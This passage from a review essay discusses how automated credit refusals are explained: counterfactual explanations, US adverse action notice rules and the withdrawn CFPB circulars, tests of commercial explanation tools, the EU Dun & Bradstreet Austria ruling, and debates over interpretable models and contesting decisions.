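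Explanations can also leave people some freedom by giving a range instead of a single target. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, explained mock loan refusals to 252 people. Some received one exact set of values that the model would accept, and others received a range for each value, such as an income between \$1,000 and \$1,500. Those who received ranges gave more correct answers about the model and were more confident in them. The format, whether numbers, sentences or pictures, affected people's speed but not their understanding.

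In VanNostrand and colleagues' study, unlike Hase and Bansal's, people who felt they understood the model answered more questions correctly, possibly because the method used guarantees approval everywhere in the range. Baer and colleagues likewise found that ratings matched accuracy only when explanations were fully correct. If the guarantee explains the difference, people's confidence is informative mainly when someone has already verified the explanation.

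Studies that follow real people are much rarer than methods for advising them. Upadhyay and colleagues cite surveys that list more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals, and another that found user tests for only 21% of the roughly 100 methods it covered. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) presents a questionnaire that measures whether people think they could act on an explanation, but does not establish whether they actually could. None of these studies followed refused applicants who acted on a recommendation and applied again, so they provide no estimate of how often such advice leads to a loan or how often the borrower then repays it.

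## Explanations given with real credit decisions

An applicant who is refused credit in the United States usually gets a short list of reasons called an adverse action notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they deny credit, close an account or worsen its terms, or to tell people how to obtain those reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, publishes an official commentary on what a notice must contain.

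### What an American notice contains

Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must name the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must accurately describe factors it considered. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must include a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repayment.

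The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. In the commentary's example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people would guess that the residence was too short, but they would not know from "number of credit cards" whether they had too many or too few.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that has used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score and not the lender's decision, so listing them does not satisfy the duty to give reasons. An applicant may therefore receive two lists, one explaining the score and one explaining the decision.

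### How lenders choose the reasons

The commentary accepts two methods for choosing reasons from a scoring system. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average. One method takes the average over applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other takes it over all applicants.

Suppose a lender requires 60 points and an applicant has 45:

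| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Most points available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 5 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Use of available credit | 10 | 20 | 18 | 25 |
| Recent inquiries | 12 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Income | 18 | 15 | 16 | 33 |
| Total | 45 | 62 | 68 | |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant's largest shortfall is in use of available credit (10 points), followed by credit history (7 points). Compared with all applicants, the largest shortfall is in credit history (15 points), followed by use of available credit (8 points). For a score that adds up points, these shortfalls are the SHAP values from the common version of the method with the sign reversed, so the two accepted methods are feature attributions with different baselines.

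Neither list shows the applicant how to get approved. Reducing credit use to the level of people who just passed would gain 10 points, which isn't enough. Paying off the cards completely would gain 15, which is just enough. A longer credit history takes time. Income appears on neither list because this applicant's income is above average, yet a large enough increase would also gain the missing 15 points. A correct list of reasons can therefore include something the applicant can't change soon and omit something that would reverse the decision.

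A notice lists factors, and a counterfactual gives new values for them. Using either as advice means assuming that the applicant can make the change and that the model will stay the same until the next application. The lender also has to choose which factors or changes to mention, although the applicant knows their own circumstances better. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) called this difficulty the "autonomy paradox" in *The hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations and principal reasons*.

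Many complex models have no fixed points for each factor, so a lender needs another way to divide the score. The commentary allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but doesn't explain how to judge similarity when there are no points to compare. The choice of method can matter legally. In the earlier example of a file with both annual and monthly income, one version of SHAP gave half the attribution to the monthly figure, which the model ignored. A notice that listed monthly income would arguably break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors the lender actually scored.

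### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for its refusals, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. A note added that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when the listed reasons don't accurately reflect the decision.

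The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars were policy statements for enforcement authorities, so withdrawing them did not change the Act, the regulation or the commentary. A lender that sends inaccurate reasons still breaks the rules, whatever kind of model it uses. But the bureau no longer has a circular in force stating that complexity is no excuse or warning lenders to check their explanation methods.

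The 2022 circular also said that Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, by making lenders explain refusals, and to help applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* likewise connects notices with recourse for people refused because of inaccurate data. Naming a factor is often enough to make someone check their record, but it helps much less when the record is right and the person wants to plan a change.

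### Tests of commercial tools

Some lenders buy software that produces the reasons they give for credit decisions. Zest AI (2025) sells such software, so it has an interest in showing that its own method works. It warns that inferior methods can lead to inaccurate notices, and reports an experiment that it says validates its own.

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports a more independent test, which FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, ran with researchers at Stanford. Seven companies, including Zest AI, applied their tools to the same four credit models: a logistic regression, a simple neural network with few features, an XGBoost model and a complex neural network with hundreds of features. The researchers added open-source tools for comparison. Four companies also supplied their own models. All the models used credit bureau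 records from 2009 to 2017 for a representative sample of US consumers.

The researchers judged the tools on three measures:

- Fidelity is how reliably a tool identifies features that are related to the model's decision.
- Consistency is how far different tools identify the same features.
- Usability is whether the information lets someone carry out a task, such as helping a consumer improve their chance of approval.

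The study covered refusal notices, discrimination and the management of risk from models, and some tools identified relevant information in each area. No tool or approach performed best in all three areas or on every task. Lenders therefore need to test a tool on their own models, for the purpose they intend.

The three measures are also not interchangeable. Tools built on the same method may agree because they share a fault. Tests by Cheon and colleagues showed that a feature can count heavily in a refusal even when the applicant cannot usefully change it, so fidelity does not guarantee usability either.

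Blattner and colleagues worked with realistic data but not models in actual use. The credit bureau also required them to hide the descriptions of some features, so the companies that built models could apply less knowledge of lending than a real lender would. The results may therefore understate what a lender could achieve with models and tools that it knows well.

### The European ruling

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified how this right applies to credit scores in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

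The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. But the information the firm later gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The firm also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had done enough.

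When she challenged that decision, another Austrian court appointed an expert to say what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the other information.

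The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

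This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it would give the direction and size of a change, which an American notice can leave out. But the court offered it as one suitable way to explain a decision and did not require it. The variation also doesn't have to be something the person could bring about. The expert's examples of the data behind the score included date of birth and sex. Learning that a different date of birth would have changed the result could help someone challenge the decision, but it would be useless as advice.

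That fits the court's holding that the right is mainly meant to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. A firm also can't refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling interprets EU law, and the Austrian court still has to apply it to the dispute.

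### Whether to use simpler models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that important decisions should use models that people can understand directly. An explanation that matched a complex model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If explanations are right 90% of the time, the reader can't tell which 10% are wrong. An explanation may also reproduce a model's outputs using different features. For example, a rule based on race might predict a crime-risk model's outputs fairly well even if the model doesn't use race, because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

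Rudin also rejects the assumption that simpler models must be less accurate. With structured data and meaningful features, she writes, the difference is often insignificant. Her main example is COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted rearrest equally well. More factors also mean more chances for error. If each has a 1% chance of a typing mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 is

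$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%.$$

Rudin's argument about unfaithful explanations is strongest against methods like LIME, which fit a second model to imitate the first. It does not apply in the same way to a counterfactual that the lender has checked, because that counterfactual accurately reports the real model's decision on one other input. Her other complaint, that explanations often leave out too much, still applies to it.

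A lender can test whether simple models are less accurate than complex ones by training both kinds on its own data. Blattner and colleagues point out that more accurate models could help lenders approve more people who will repay their loans and fewer who can't afford them. Replacing a complex model that does this with a less accurate simple one would harm some of those people, but if a simple model does equally well, there is little reason to accept the extra difficulty of explaining a complex one.

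Zest AI disputes the case for "interpretable" models, attributing that case to "legacy industry participants", and says its own methods differ from the problematic "post hoc" ones. Rudin sees a commercial motive on the other side, since companies that charge per prediction could lose their profits if a transparent model did the same job. Both motives are plausible, but neither shows which kind of model is better for a particular loan product.

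Even with a fully transparent model, someone still has to work out what applicants can do to get approved. The linear credit models that Ustun and colleagues and Kothari and colleagues tested sometimes rewarded late payments or left applicants with no route to approval, though such faults are easier to find in a simple model.

### Whether counterfactuals help people contest decisions

Wachter and colleagues made a more modest case for counterfactuals, arguing that lenders can provide them without revealing the model's internal workings and that laypeople can understand them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) quotes a passage in which Wachter and colleagues wrote that counterfactuals "could be helpful for contesting decisions" and could protect people more than the GDPR then envisaged.

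Huang and Grote reply that a counterfactual chosen as advice is usually the wrong one for a complaint. Advice should mention things people can change, whereas a complaint about discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as race or age. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. To complain, he would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. It would not help him to learn that a PhD would also have got him one. Even the right counterfactual would not be enough, since he would also have to show that his illness caused the poor result and was irrelevant to the job.

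A single counterfactual can't rule out discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman even if either her race or her sex were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. With two suspect features, there are three combinations of changes to check, and with five there are 31, even if each feature has only one alternative value. An employer or lender that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose could leave out the damaging ones.

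A model that has no input for race but discriminates through postcode would pass Huang and Grote's test, because its counterfactuals can't change race. Detecting this discrimination requires information about other applicants, which a single person's counterfactuals don't contain.

Mistakes in the data call for a different remedy. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it mentioned that ratio and she noticed that her real ratio already met the target. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be simpler. Colorado will require something similar from 1 January 2027, when banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct inaccuracies (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI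 law means for banks*).

Correct data and a generally accurate model can still produce a wrong decision about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that has left him with too much iron. A counterfactual about his diet would give him grounds to object only if he knew enough medicine to see why the usual pattern does not apply to him.

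They therefore propose letting people query the model a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the law. This would give refused applicants some of the direct access that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for finding out how a model behaves. One query is enough to test one suspected change, so even a few could help someone with a specific complaint, though they would be less useful to someone with no idea what went wrong.

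Huang and Grote acknowledge that the proposal also has drawbacks. Many queries could reveal private information or let someone reconstruct the model, and case workers are expensive. Some people would use what they learned to game the model, and those who are already privileged would probably be better at it. These objections matter more for a €10 phone contract than for a mortgage. Huang and Grote don't insist on this system, but they warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap remedy that works without institutional support.

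### What lending practice cannot show

Outsiders have difficulty checking whether the reasons on a notice are accurate because they need access to the lender's model. The Austrian customer had reason to doubt her explanation because it contradicted the decision, but more than five years passed between the first court ruling in her favour and the judgment in Luxembourg. Most applicants see no such contradiction. Shavit and Moses were able to query a public FICO estimator, but such access is rare, and the tool estimates a credit score, not any particular lender's decision.

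Even accurate notices may not help applicants, and the notice rules don't require lenders to find out whether people acted on the reasons, applied again or repaid a later loan. A lender could search its own files for people who reapplied, but they would be a misleading sample. People who couldn't act on the reasons may never reapply, and some who do would have improved their finances anyway. The lender may also have changed its model between the two applications.

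A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. A lender could send some refused applicants the usual list of factors and others a checked counterfactual or a plan, then follow everyone, including those who never reapplied to that lender. It would need to record both approvals and repayments, because advice that encouraged applicants to game the model could raise approvals without improving repayment.
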